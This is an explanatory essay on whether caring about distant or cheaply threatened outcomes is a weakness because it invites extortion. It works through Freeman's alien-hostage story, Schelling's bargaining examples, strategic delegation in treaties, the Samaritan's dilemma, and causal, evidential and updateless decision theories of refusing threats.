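# Extortion and Concern for Distant Outcomes: Does Being Exploitable Count Against Caring?

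## The argument and where it comes from

Extortion is the practice of threatening someone with harm in order to collect payment for not carrying it out. It works only on people who care about the thing under threat, so a kidnapper can get nothing for a hostage whom nobody would miss. Some writers on ethics and strategy have inferred that caring about something is a weakness, because extortionists can exploit it, and that an agent might do better with fewer concerns. The inference is most tempting for distant concerns, which are preferences about things that are far off in space or time, or out of causal contact altogether, and that do not affect the holder's own life. A parent who stopped loving a child in order to be safe from kidnappers would clearly lose more than they gained. It is less clear what anyone would lose by ceasing to care about people who will live in a million years, or about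 minds running on a stranger's computer.

A compact statement of the argument appeared in May 2011 in the comments under Tim Freeman's short story *The Aliens have Landed!* (2011) on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and decision-making.

### Fred, Thud and the spheres

General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him with the news that 2,376 aliens have arrived and that humanity must surrender. The aliens are black spheres two inches across, so fragile that one crumbles to sand when Thud squeezes it, but they promise to build two more in the outer Solar System for each one that humans destroy. Some years earlier, a few people had put copies of their own brain states on the Internet, and the aliens picked up the data with radio telescopes. The spheres are now running a trillion copies of those people and torturing them, and will continue until Earth marches its ten billion citizens into death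 camps. Fred reports that humans have ruled out a bluff by analysing the spheres and the aliens' engineering diagrams. He argues that surrender would increase total utility, because there are a hundred simulated victims for every citizen and each is suffering something much worse than death, but Thud fires him and tries to go back to sleep.

The second scene is set on an analyst's couch. Fred now works as a short-order cook and has nightmares about the simulations, while Thud, as far as Fred can tell, doesn't care. Fred admits that he never chose to care about simulated people (it "just sort of happened" as he grew up) and that he can find no inconsistency in Thud's indifference. He also admits that he too would prefer that the aliens couldn't manipulate him. The analyst hands him a list of steps for changing his preferences. Fred has already said that he doesn't want to change them, and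 the story ends before he decides.

One reader soon pointed out that the aliens didn't need simulations. They could kidnap nine tenths of the human race and demand that the remaining tenth kill themselves. Another blamed the whole difficulty on the "crazy notion" that other minds' welfare should matter to us merely because they exist and have experiences like ours. A third gave the explanation most relevant to this report, that the "problem" is that preferences others can easily thwart are risky to have, because they make their holder more vulnerable to extortion.

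The commenter gave an example without suffering, in which someone prefers that no heaps containing a non-prime number of pebbles exist. Aliens can build enormous numbers of these heaps on their home planet, send pictures, and demand whatever they want. Therefore, the argument goes, it is crazy and stupid to care about non-prime heaps. The commenter added that the argument yields the heuristic that the farther away something is, the more stupid and crazy it is to care about it.

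The heaps echo an older parable, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. None of them can explain what makes a heap correct, though they once ended a war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles by placing a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, which multiply to 1,957. The heaps illustrate the mechanism very well, since they show that extortion needs only a preference and no victim. But they support the conclusion less than they seem to, because most readers already think it silly to care about pebble heaps and would think so even if no alien had used a photograph of them for extortion.

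The wording also leaves open whether the commenter fully accepts the argument. The commenter says directly that such preferences are risky, but introduces the conclusion that it is therefore stupid to hold them with "the argument goes" and doesn't plainly endorse it.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The agent has a cheaply thwarted preference, meaning that another party can ruin the object of the preference at small cost to itself.
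2. This makes threats profitable. The other party can issue a demand, and risks very little on execution (carrying out the threat) if the agent refuses.
3. Threats cost the agent. It either pays the demand or refuses and sees the thing it cares about ruined. Call the loss it can expect from threats, whichever it does, its exposure.
4. Exposure is a reason not to hold the preference.
5. Exposure grows with distance. So the farther away a thing is, the more foolish it is to care about it.

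The first three steps are about strategy, and someone could accept all of them and regard the result as bad luck, as an owner of valuable paintings might regard the risk of burglary. The fourth step treats this disadvantage as a reason against caring, and the argument depends mostly on that step. Other readers in the thread replied that the fault lies in giving in, that the argument proves too much, and that ceasing to care would not keep the aliens away.

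The step about distance is the least developed, because the commenter gave no reason for it, but there are two possible reasons. First, a distant thing is hard to protect. Nobody on Earth can go to the aliens' home planet and knock down a heap there, for example. Second, a distant thing tends to give nothing back to the person who cares about it, so there is less benefit to weigh against the risk of extortion. Someone in the thread argued similarly that caring about China makes sense because a person can travel there and back, so the concern could at least affect the rest of that person's life.

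Freeman's story, though, fits the heuristic badly. Fred has one of the spheres in his pocket, and the simulated people are suffering a few inches from the general's hand. They make such good hostages because the aliens need almost no resources to run a trillion of them. Outcomes that are distant are often also easy to produce, but these are separate properties, and the first three steps rely on ease of production rather than distance.

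The extortion argument has to outweigh the ordinary case for caring about distant people, which is short and strong. If someone can be helped, it seems not to matter whether they live next door or ten thousand kilometres away. Stefan Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* sets out the parallel thought about time before challenging it. Suppose the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. Nobody has less reason today to buy a present for a partner's birthday tomorrow, so the mere passage of time seems to carry no moral weight. Even a small discount for time has extreme results. If goods in any year count for 99.99 per cent of goods a year earlier, present interests are more than 10^43 times as important as those of people in a million years. Ties of family, friendship and gratitude do justify extra concern for some people, but Riedener notes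 that everyone still owes considerable concern to complete strangers. A commenter under Freeman's story made the point with a paralysed man who has two weeks to live and can press a button that gives him one dollar now and kills a billion people in China after his death. Nothing that happens in China can ever affect him, yet hardly anyone would call pressing the button the only sane choice. Riedener does conclude that people should care less about the far future than about their contemporaries, because equal concern would make their lives less authentic and less meaningful. His reason concerns the carer's own life, whereas the extortion argument makes the wisdom of a concern depend on what third parties could do with it.

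### Extortion, trade and the baseline

The argument relies on a distinction between threats and offers of a deal, which is harder to state than it looks. One commenter in the thread first suggested that "I'll give you something good if you pay me" is trade, while "I won't do something bad to you if you pay me" is extortion. Another replied with the example of a neighbour who offers to turn down his loud music for ten dollars. In one version, he says he just loves loud music and never meant to disturb anyone. In the other, he says he plays it loud so that people will pay him to stop. He is selling the absence of something bad in both versions, but he is an extortionist only in the second.

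To use invented numbers, suppose the noise is as bad for the listener as losing 30 dollars, and the neighbour asks for 10 dollars to stop. Once he has made the offer, the listener has the same choices in both versions. He can refuse and lose 30, or pay and lose 10. The versions differ in what would have happened if no offer had been possible. The music-lover would have played his music anyway, so the listener would have lost 30, and the chance to pay is worth 20 dollars to him. The other man would have had no reason to make any noise, so the listener would have lost nothing, and the demand leaves him at least 10 dollars worse off.

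The baseline is what would have happened had no demand been possible. Extortion is threatening to make someone worse off than the baseline unless they meet a demand, whereas trade leaves both sides at least as well off as the baseline. By this definition, the aliens in the story are extortionists, because they want no information from the people they torture and use the torture only to get their demand met.

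The payoffs that remain after the demand are not enough to distinguish extortion from trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis from a site on risks of severe future suffering, likewise observes that extortion has the payoff structure of bargaining over gains from trade, since both parties do better with a settlement than with an executed threat. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, also finds little difference between extortion and trade offers apart from the "default point", his term for the baseline.

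A small game shows where the baseline enters. The extortionist either leaves things at the default or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extortionist either carries out the threat or drops it. For this to be extortion the players must rank the outcomes in a particular way:

- The extortionist likes the victim's surrender best of all.
- The extortionist ranks execution below dropping the threat, and also below the default, so that carrying it out is a real cost.
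- The victim ranks surrender below the default.
- The victim ranks execution below the default.

Without the last condition, there is only hard bargaining, in which each side threatens to walk away and doing so returns everyone to where they started. Thud does not meet this condition. He ranks a trillion tortured simulations equally with none, so the aliens' threat cannot leave him worse off than where he started.

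The game specifies the default, but in real disputes people disagree about what it is, and Armstrong has collected examples elsewhere. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was obviously no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought it equally obvious that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default began to look like nuclear war, and compared with nuclear war, practically nothing counts as extortion. In a dispute over a proposed pay cut, the union's default is the company's tradition of decent wages, while management's is staying profitable in a declining industry. Negotiators also try to change the default deliberately. For example, an envoy might present a threat as a forecast by saying that he is personally content but can't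 answer for his army once it arrives.

Intentions complicate the matter further. A photographer who photographs an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is a blackmailer. If the couple wandered into a shot of someone else, a fee for suppressing it looks more like a charge for a service. Then suppose that photographers who don't work where such couples meet can't make a profit and quit. The ones who remain all work in those places, though none of them chose the spot with blackmail in mind. Armstrong concludes that norms play a large part in setting a default, and that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour to it. Whether a demand is fair is a separate question from whether it is extortion. Many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion on some choices of default, though they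 demanded fair treatment.

Ginsburg and Shechtman complain that the legal literature has also failed to define blackmail in a way that separates it from lawful threats in ordinary business. A key employee, for example, commits no crime by threatening to quit when it would hurt the employer most. Russell Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), discusses one of the original uses of the word, for the tribute in cattle or labour that English people living along the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. Hardin counts this as an ordinary exchange of services if the chieftains were selling protection against other raiders, but as extortion if they were selling protection against themselves.

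The baseline test gives the same result as Hardin's account only if the chieftains would have stayed at home if there had been no tribute to collect. Strictly, a chieftain who would have driven off the cattle anyway is like the neighbour who loves loud music. Most people will still want to call him an extortionist, just as they will want to condemn a passer-by who demands 1,000 dollars to pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if he would otherwise have walked on. Their baseline is what the other party ought to have done. That may be the better baseline for judging conduct, but what the other party would in fact have done is the right one for predicting whether a concern attracts threats, because only someone who makes noise in order to be paid is acting because of what his target cares about.

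Concern can also leave its holder worse off when nobody makes a threat. In another case from the thread, aliens from Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, are about to sign a contract to supply Earth with tons of niobium in return for tons of cobalt. They then reveal that they keep billions of cloned humans as indentured labourers in the mines of the Trojan asteroids. The clones live tolerably well, but the aliens offer to improve their lives further by feeding them ice cream if Earth will send the cobalt and forgo the niobium. Refusing would leave the clones as they were, so the offer is not extortion. A negotiator like Fred might still give up the niobium for the clones' sake, whereas one like Thud would get it.

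Whether Fred has lost anything depends on the measure. His concern has cost Earth the full price of the cobalt in metal, but he is better off by his own preferences, since he accepted only because he prefers ice cream for billions to a shipment of niobium. The aliens may be charging far more than the ice cream costs them, but that is an objection to the price. Extortion leaves him below the baseline by his own ranking whether he pays or refuses, so it is safe to infer a loss from a threat. Inferring a loss from an offer like this one requires judging Fred's bargain by Thud's preferences.

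## The case that cheaply thwarted preferences are a liability

The extortion argument is strongest when it takes no view on whether distant things matter. Its defender can grant Fred that the simulated people are real victims and that their suffering is terrible, and claim only that his concern for them makes matters worse. Comparing two people who differ in one preference shows how this could be true.

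### Fred and Thud compared

Suppose an extortionist could ruin some distant thing. If he did, Fred would lose v and Thud would lose nothing. Fred will pay any demand d smaller than v. The extortionist has no wish to ruin the thing for its own sake, so at baseline it stays intact. Threatening to ruin it costs him c. For simplicity, assume he spends c whether or not his target pays, much as the aliens would have to pile up their pebbles before photographing them.

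1. Fred compares losing d with losing v. Since d is smaller, he pays.
2. The extortionist foresees this. Threatening Fred will earn him d − c, so it is worth doing whenever d exceeds c.
3. He can find a suitable demand whenever c is less than v, because any figure between the two will do.
4. Thud compares losing d with losing nothing, so he refuses every demand, however small.
5. The extortionist foresees this too. Threatening Thud would cost him c and bring in nothing, so he leaves Thud alone.

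With invented values of 100 for v, 1 for c and 60 for d, the results are:

| What happens | Fred | Thud | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | −60 | −60 | +59 |
| The target refuses and loses the thing | −100 | 0 | −1 |

Fred and Thud differ only in the bottom row, but that difference is why the extortionist approaches Fred and not Thud. Fred ends up 60 below the baseline, while Thud stays at it. The extortionist could also have demanded 99, in which case Fred would have kept the thing but lost nearly all it was worth to him. Paying doesn't remove the preference either, so if the same demand arrives next month, Fred faces the same choice. If he pays again, he will have spent 120 to protect something he values at 100.

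A threat is also easier to believe when the extortionist would lose little by carrying it out. If he would still have to spend resources after the target refuses, following through would only lose him those resources, so the target may expect him to back down. Schelling (1960) describes in *The Strategy of Conflict* how a threatener can solve this problem by staking something, such as his reputation, on following through. He must stand to lose more by backing down than by carrying out the threat. An extortionist who can do the damage at almost no loss to himself therefore needs almost no stake.

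The best point in the argument's favour is that Fred's concern for the distant thing puts it at risk. Nobody has a reason to endanger it in order to threaten Thud, so it would be safe if everyone were like Thud, whereas in Fred's world it is safe only for as long as he keeps paying. Fred wants the thing to stay intact, so he has a reason, by his own standards, to wish that extortionists had never met anyone who cared about it.

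Schelling finds the same pattern in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, governing in the Duke's place, plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him as well. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo finds her attractive and proposes a dishonourable bargain. She declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Angelo gains nothing from the torture itself, but he can use the threat of it once there is someone who cares about the prisoner and can hear the threat. By showing her concern, she has given him a motive to hurt her brother. She could have avoided this by hiding her concern as well as by lacking it, although she would not have come to plead if she had none.

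### Immunity to threats

It is well established that a weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson recalls that the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of whether a party can make firm commitments. A person who cannot give way has an advantage over one who can, provided the other side knows it. The same is true of a person who cannot be swayed by threats.

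Schelling gives several ways to escape extortion by becoming a worse target. A person could drug his brain, move somewhere conspicuously remote, have a court impound his assets, or break the hand he signs cheques with. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This gave pirates less to gain from demanding tribute, though the law can look cruel to their victims. The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because nobody gains by threatening a voter who can't prove how he voted.

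These defences change the target's ability to pay, to hear the threat or to prove that he has complied, but not what he cares about. Schelling comes closer to the extortion argument when he reports that inmates of mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them "less susceptible to disciplinary threats" and better able to coerce others. A patient who cares little about being injured can threaten to cut a vein, and the staff have little to threaten him with in return. But Schelling says his report is second-hand, and he offers it only as an illustration.

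Schelling notes that troops from outside the city put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed, and he suggests that the federal troops at Little Rock may also have had some immunity to intimidation. A local policeman has to live among the rioters afterwards, so they can threaten him with ostracism or violence without saying a word. A soldier from elsewhere has less to lose in the town, but he is also worse at recognizing the threats. Schelling gives weight to both explanations, so the troops are only partial evidence that having fewer local attachments made them harder to intimidate.

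One of Schelling's examples counts against changing one's values as a tactic. It comes from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of the book. A buyer wants a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to him, partly because it is near his business, and would like to convince the seller that he won't pay more than 16,000. He could make this true by moving his business, so that the house really was worth only 16,000 to him. But even if he then got it for 16,000, he would be no better off than if he had paid 20,000 without moving. He does much better to keep his business where it is and make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. The bet makes any higher price a loss for him, while the house remains worth 20,000 to him.

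A defender of the extortion argument can reply that the buyer lost something by moving because the house was useful to him. The case for the distance heuristic depends on the separate question of whether Fred loses anything comparable when he stops caring about a distant thing.

### Sending someone who cares less

Economists who study treaties have analyzed in some detail the advantage of caring less. They use the term "strategic delegation" for choosing a representative whose preferences differ from one's own in order to get a better deal.

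Suppose smoke from a neighbouring country drifts over the border. The voters who suffer from it value a clean-up at 100, and the clean-up would cost the neighbour 40. The two governments negotiate a payment that splits the gain evenly. If the voters send an envoy who shares their view, the gain is 60, each side takes 30, and the payment is 70. If they send one who values the clean-up at only 60, the gain he sees is 20, each side takes 10, and the payment falls to 50. The voters still value the clean-up at 100, so they are 20 better off than if they had sent the first envoy. But an envoy who values the clean-up at 30 will refuse to cover the neighbour's costs, and there will be no treaty.

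Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International environmental agreements and strategic voting*, apply this reasoning to elected governments. Voters in each country first choose a government, and the governments then negotiate environmental policy. A voter can gain by supporting a candidate who is less green than she is, because a government that minds pollution less will concede less to stop it. But voters in the other country have the same incentive. In the extreme case of fully global pollution, which harms everyone wherever it comes from, Buchholz and colleagues find that the elected politicians ignore the environment and their agreement achieves nothing.

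The result is awkward for both sides of the dispute over extortion. It shows that people who care a great deal about an outcome can do better, judged by their own undiminished concern for it, if they care less while negotiating. It also shows that when everyone does this, they can lose what they were bargaining for.

The direction of the effect also depends on the setting. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* models two different countries that cannot pay each other, and finds that voters in one elect a government greener than the median voter, while voters in the other elect one that is less green. The resulting treaty still cuts pollution more than no cooperation would. Spycher's *Elections and Political Polarisation* adds re-election to a model of a treaty between two countries. Green incumbents must scale back their ambitions severely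 to get a treaty ratified at home, whereas "brown" incumbents, who care less about the environment, face fewer constraints and can shift the burden of cutting pollution abroad. She concludes that voters' motive to delegate strategically gives brown governments a built-in advantage.

These negotiations support the extortion argument because the mechanism is similar. The more a party would mind having no agreement, the more it will concede and the more the other side can demand. The negotiations need not involve extortion themselves, since a government that walks away may just leave its neighbour with the pollution it already had.

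### The Samaritan's dilemma

Someone can also exploit another person's concern without threatening them or asking for anything. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), Buchanan considers a donor who can choose whether to help and a recipient in need who can choose whether to work. He distinguishes active and passive versions of the dilemma. The table below shows the active version, with each party's outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and the donor's ranking first in each cell.

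| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Donor does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The donor prefers to help whether the recipient works (4 rather than 2) or not (3 rather than 1). The recipient knows this, so he can ignore the bottom row, where the donor doesn't help. In the top row, the recipient does better by not working, so the donor gets 3 instead of 4.

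The donor might warn that he will help only if the recipient works. But if the recipient doesn't work, refusing to help will give the donor his worst outcome, so the warning is hard to believe. Thud wouldn't help whether or not the recipient worked, and a recipient who expected nothing from him would work, since 2 is better than 1.

The dilemma broadens the case against caring, because a donor can suffer from it without meeting an extortionist. But it is milder than extortion. If help had been impossible, the recipient would have worked and the donor would have had a payoff of 2, and even the exploited donor gets more than that. Fred, by contrast, ends up below his baseline whether he pays or refuses.

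It is also not obvious that concern causes the trouble. Buchanan assumed nothing about why Samaritans help. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma. To make sense of the dilemma's different versions, the model must also assume that helping someone who doesn't reciprocate bothers the Samaritan. That is plausible, since a donor who cared only about the recipient's happiness would have little reason to object when he took the money and rested, so a donor who does object is partly objecting to being taken advantage of.

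The same study nevertheless gives the extortion argument some support. A column in ProMarket explains that Buchanan's essay was about both the harm that help can do to its recipients and strategic courage, which is the willingness to withhold help now so that people behave better later. According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage. If that holds for extortion, people who care a great deal have more to lose from a threat and are also less likely to resist it.

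### Why distance might matter

The comparison between Fred and Thud doesn't involve distance. A defender of the distance heuristic therefore has to show that distance either makes threats easier or makes the concern less worth having, and there is a reasonable case for both.

Owners can protect nearby things by locking them up, watching them and calling the police, all of which raises an extortionist's expected costs. Suppose a neighbour threatens to burn down Fred's barn, which Fred values at 100. The matches cost the neighbour 1, but he has a one in ten chance of going to prison, which would be as bad for him as losing 500. His expected cost is therefore 51, so he can profit only if he demands more than that, and Fred will pay no more than 100. If the chance of prison is one in five, the expected cost rises to 101, which is more than Fred would pay. An extortionist beyond the reach of any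 police force, who can do equal damage for 1, could profit from any demand between 1 and 100.

Schelling estimated that an ordinary high-school graduate had to work fairly hard to produce more than $3,000 or $4,000 of value a year, but could destroy a hundred times as much if he set his mind to it. On those figures, he would do far better as an extortionist than as a mechanic or a clerk. Schelling thought it fortunate that extortion usually requires the extortionist to identify himself and communicate with his victim, because this exposes him. Exposure adds to the risk for a local extortionist, but it doesn't deter one whom the victim can't reach. The aliens in the story even gave the humans a map of their positions.

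Being out of reach also prevents retaliation. Some readers of the story wanted to go to war with the aliens or hack into the spheres, and one suggested building supercomputers to simulate and torture aliens in return. Such plans might work against spheres on Earth whose design humans have studied. But if the spheres are in the outer Solar System where nobody can find them, the extortionist has complete control over what the person cares about, and the person has no way to make the extortionist worse off.

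Distance does hinder the extortionist in one way, because he has to prove that he can do what he threatens. The humans in the story believed the aliens only after analysing the spheres. If Fred can't see what is happening to a distant thing, he has less reason to believe a threat against it, or to believe that the extortionist will spare it if Fred gives in.

The rest of the case is that some concerns do little for the person who has them. Schelling's house buyer gave up something real when he moved his business, and so would anyone who stopped caring about their health or their friends. But if Fred stopped caring about pebbles on another planet, his meals, work and friendships would carry on as before, and he would be free of one kind of threat. On this view, he would gain protection and lose nothing. The argument leaves out what happens to the pebbles, which Fred would say is the only thing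 that made the concern worth having.

### What the comparison assumes

In the comparison, Fred pays every time. If he refused every demand and the extortionist knew it, threatening him would cost 1 and bring in nothing, so he would be as safe as Thud without caring any less. The defender therefore has to explain why Fred can't adopt a refusal policy, a settled disposition not to pay extortionists. The finding that more altruistic Samaritans show less strategic courage suggests that he might find this hard, but not that he couldn't do it.

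Thud's safety depends on what the extortionist knows. If the extortionist is unsure whether a target will pay, a threat is worth making when the chance of payment multiplied by d exceeds c. With a demand of 60 and a cost of 1, he breaks even at one chance in sixty, so Thud is safe only if the extortionist is more than 98 per cent sure that Thud won't pay. The low cost that made Fred such a good target also makes it worth threatening anyone who might be like him. Schelling warns that the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the threatener has committed himself, because after that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives.

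The last assumption is that Fred can stop caring. The comparison is between two men who already have different preferences, but the advice requires one man to become the other. Most of Schelling's defences are things a person can choose to do, such as moving away or tying up his money. Fred never chose to care about simulated people, and he may not be able to choose to stop. He could try to act as though he had changed, but if the extortionist doesn't believe him and carries out the threat, Fred still loses the full 100.

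## The reply that the fault lies in giving in

Fred does what extortionists demand because he cares about the distant thing and because he gives in whenever he considers the loss worse than meeting the demand. One reader of Freeman's story complained that the caring gets all the blame in the extortion argument, and asked whether there was a standard name for the fallacy of deriving an absurdity from more than one assumption without noticing that there is more than one. It is absurd that a few thousand fragile spheres could get humanity to march into death camps, but this would happen only if humanity both cared about the simulated people and followed a decision procedure that gives in to extortion. Anyone who finds the result unacceptable can therefore change the procedure and still care about the simulated people.

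This shows that nobody has to give up caring. It doesn't yet show that refusing is any better, because Fred will still mind if he refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat. Refusing protects what he cares about only if it makes threats less likely.

Another commenter in the thread turned this into a test based on how surrendering or refusing affects the probability that the aliens would have issued their ultimatum. If it has no effect, humanity should surrender. If the aliens would have been sufficiently less likely to threaten a species that refuses, humanity should refuse. The commenter added that the story doesn't say which is true, so readers fall back on their intuitions about human blackmailers, who do have a reason to avoid people who never pay. Someone else wanted to go to war with extortionists who can be dissuaded, and explained that the purpose of this disposition is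 to prevent extortion rather than to start wars.

### What a refusal policy is worth

Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose an extortionist demands 10 and threatens to do something the target would regard as a loss of 100. If the target refuses, the extortionist carries out the threat half the time, so refusing leads to an average loss of 50. Extortionists threaten a known payer with probability 0.5. The table compares this with three possibilities for a known refuser.

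| Target | Chance of a threat | Average loss per threat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payer | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Known refuser, threats rare | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Known refuser, break-even point | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Known refuser, threats come regardless | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |

If a reputation for refusing lowers the chance of a threat to 0.02, the refuser does much better than the payer. At 0.1, they do equally well. If extortionists ignore the reputation, the refuser loses five times as much as the payer.

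In general, let p be the chance that a payer receives a threat and q the chance that a refuser does. Let d be the demand, h the harm, and e the chance that the extortionist carries out a refused threat. Refusing is better when q × e × h is less than p × d, or equivalently when q/p is less than d/(e × h). In the example, d/(e × h) is 10/50, so refusing is better only if it prevents more than four fifths of the threats that a payer would receive. If the extortionist always carried out refused threats, refusing would have to prevent more than nine tenths. If he demanded 40 instead of 10 and still carried out half of the refused threats, it would have to prevent more than a fifth.

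Refusal is therefore easiest to justify when the demand is large compared with the threat, and the aliens' demand is small. Fred counts the torture as more than a hundred times as bad as surrender, so if the aliens are sure to carry out their threat, d/(e × h) is below one hundredth. A refusal policy would then have to prevent more than 99 per cent of such ultimatums to be worth having by his own values. It might do so, since torturing simulations would be pointless if nobody ever gave in, but "don't give in to blackmail" is a much stronger claim here than in an ordinary case.

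Even with a successful policy, the refuser in the second row expects to lose 1, whereas Thud, who doesn't care, expects to lose nothing. A defender of the extortion argument can still say that caring leads to some loss, but most of the loss in the original comparison came from paying.

### Deciding once the threat has arrived

Refusing is the better policy in the second row, but it looks like the worse act once a demand has arrived, because the target can then either pay 10 or refuse and lose 50 on average. Decision theories, which are accounts of how a choice should depend on beliefs and preferences, disagree about whether the target should choose by comparing policies or acts.

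An agent who follows causal decision theory compares what each act would bring about. She can't change the fact that the extortionist has sent the demand, so she compares 10 with 50 and pays. She can take her reputation into account, because paying may bring further demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in can therefore cost much more than the sum demanded. But if nobody else will find out and the extortionist will never return, she pays any demand smaller than her expected loss from refusing.

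An extortionist who follows the same theory may be unable to make a credible threat, because he will drop a refused threat if he has nothing to gain from carrying it out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares his difficulty to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if he expects to be paid once they reach town. A causal agent would see no reason to pay after the rescue, so a driver who can predict this leaves him in the desert. In both cases, the agent would gain from being able to commit to an act that he will later have no reason to perform.

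An agent who follows evidential decision theory judges each act by how good an outcome she should expect given that she performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. Before any threat arrives, a decision to refuse may be good evidence that extortionists have predicted it and will stay away. But once she has read the demand, she knows that a threat was made, so refusing can no longer be evidence that none was. Unless she ignores what she has learned, she too compares 10 with 50 and pays.

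Evidential reasoning can also lead someone to pay when there is no threat at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a case called XOR blackmail in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her a million dollars. She gets a letter from an honest and very accurate predictor, who says he sent it because either the house has no termites and she will pay him a thousand dollars, or it has termites and she won't pay. Given the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent doesn't, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

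Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before the evidence came in. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, has a similar result because an agent who follows it treats her choice as fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes it, including in an extortionist's forecast of what she will do. In the example, such agents expect to lose 5 by being payers and 1 by being refusers, so they refuse even after receiving the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an updateless agent might also ignore evidence that makes a threat more credible, since being open to such evidence gives extortionists a reason to produce it.

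These theories sometimes recommend paying. If extortionists would threaten payers and refusers equally often, an updateless agent compares 5 with 25 and pays. Like the commenter, she asks how surrendering affects the chance of the ultimatum, so they reach the same answer.

### Threat-ignorers

Philosophers had already disagreed about whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt. David Gauthier argued in a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence that it is. On his view, if it is rational to intend to retaliate in order to deter an attack, then it is rational to retaliate even after deterrence has failed. Parfit (1984) rejected this kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons*, and one of his examples concerns someone who is threatened.

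Parfit assumes that people are transparent, so they can't deceive each other, and that they never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. In such a world, it would pay to become a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. Everyone would believe him, and he could make slaves of the others by threatening mutual destruction. The defence is to become a "threat-ignorer", someone who always ignores threats even when she knows this will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller wouldn't threaten her, because he would know that he'd have to carry out the threat.

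He then imagines two people on a desert island. One has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to explode it. Killing him would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that the slave's life must remain worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. To escape, the slave becomes a threat-ignorer and makes himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Parfit thinks this change is rational because the slave is very likely to gain his freedom, despite a small risk that the other man will make a new threat anyway.

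Then, by bad luck, the man with the bomb briefly forgets that his former slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both of them die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut, since refusing was disastrous for the threat-ignorer and better for no one. The threat-ignorer was "rationally irrational", much like the man in another of Parfit's cases who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats.

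Gauthier later narrowed his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that someone should stick to a plan only if she can expect to do better by sticking to it than she could have expected if she had never adopted it. By that test the refuser should hand over the coconut, because a slave's life that is worth living is better than being blown up. A defender of functional decision theory would reply that the small chance of a forgetful enemy was already part of the gamble, and that someone who gives in whenever the gamble goes badly was never a threat-ignorer.

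The extortion argument doesn't depend much on who is right. Parfit agrees that becoming a threat-ignorer can be rational, which is enough to show that targets have an alternative to caring less. The disagreement matters more to someone who can't change her dispositions at will. If she expects to find refusal irrational when the time comes, and the extortionist knows it, he will expect her to give in. Parfit's solution is for her to make herself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, which he considers false.

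### Threateners whom refusal doesn't stop

Parfit's threat-ignorer is safe because everyone can see what she is like. Real targets have to persuade extortionists that they would refuse, and even those who would give in have reason to claim this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that a rational extortionist should ignore the claim and consider only the strength of the evidence for it. A public vow can serve as evidence, much as the house buyer's bet did, if breaking it would be humiliating.

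On the earlier numbers, a refuser does better than a payer only if extortionists are likely to recognize her as a refuser. Suppose an extortionist threatens her with probability 0.02 if he recognizes her, and with probability 0.5, as he would a payer, if he doesn't. Her overall chance of a threat is then 0.5 − 0.48r, where r is the chance of recognition. This is below the break-even point of 0.1 only when r is more than five sixths. If r is one half, she faces a threat with probability 0.26 and expects to lose 13, compared with 5 for a payer.

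Where extortionists can't tell individuals apart, they must rely on how people usually respond. One person's refusal then makes her and everyone else only slightly safer, so each person is tempted to let others do the refusing. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a general disapproval of extortion would help people with unusual concerns most, because a society indifferent to a particular victim might still punish extortion. Thud doesn't care about simulated people, but he might support a rule against paying anyone who tortures them.

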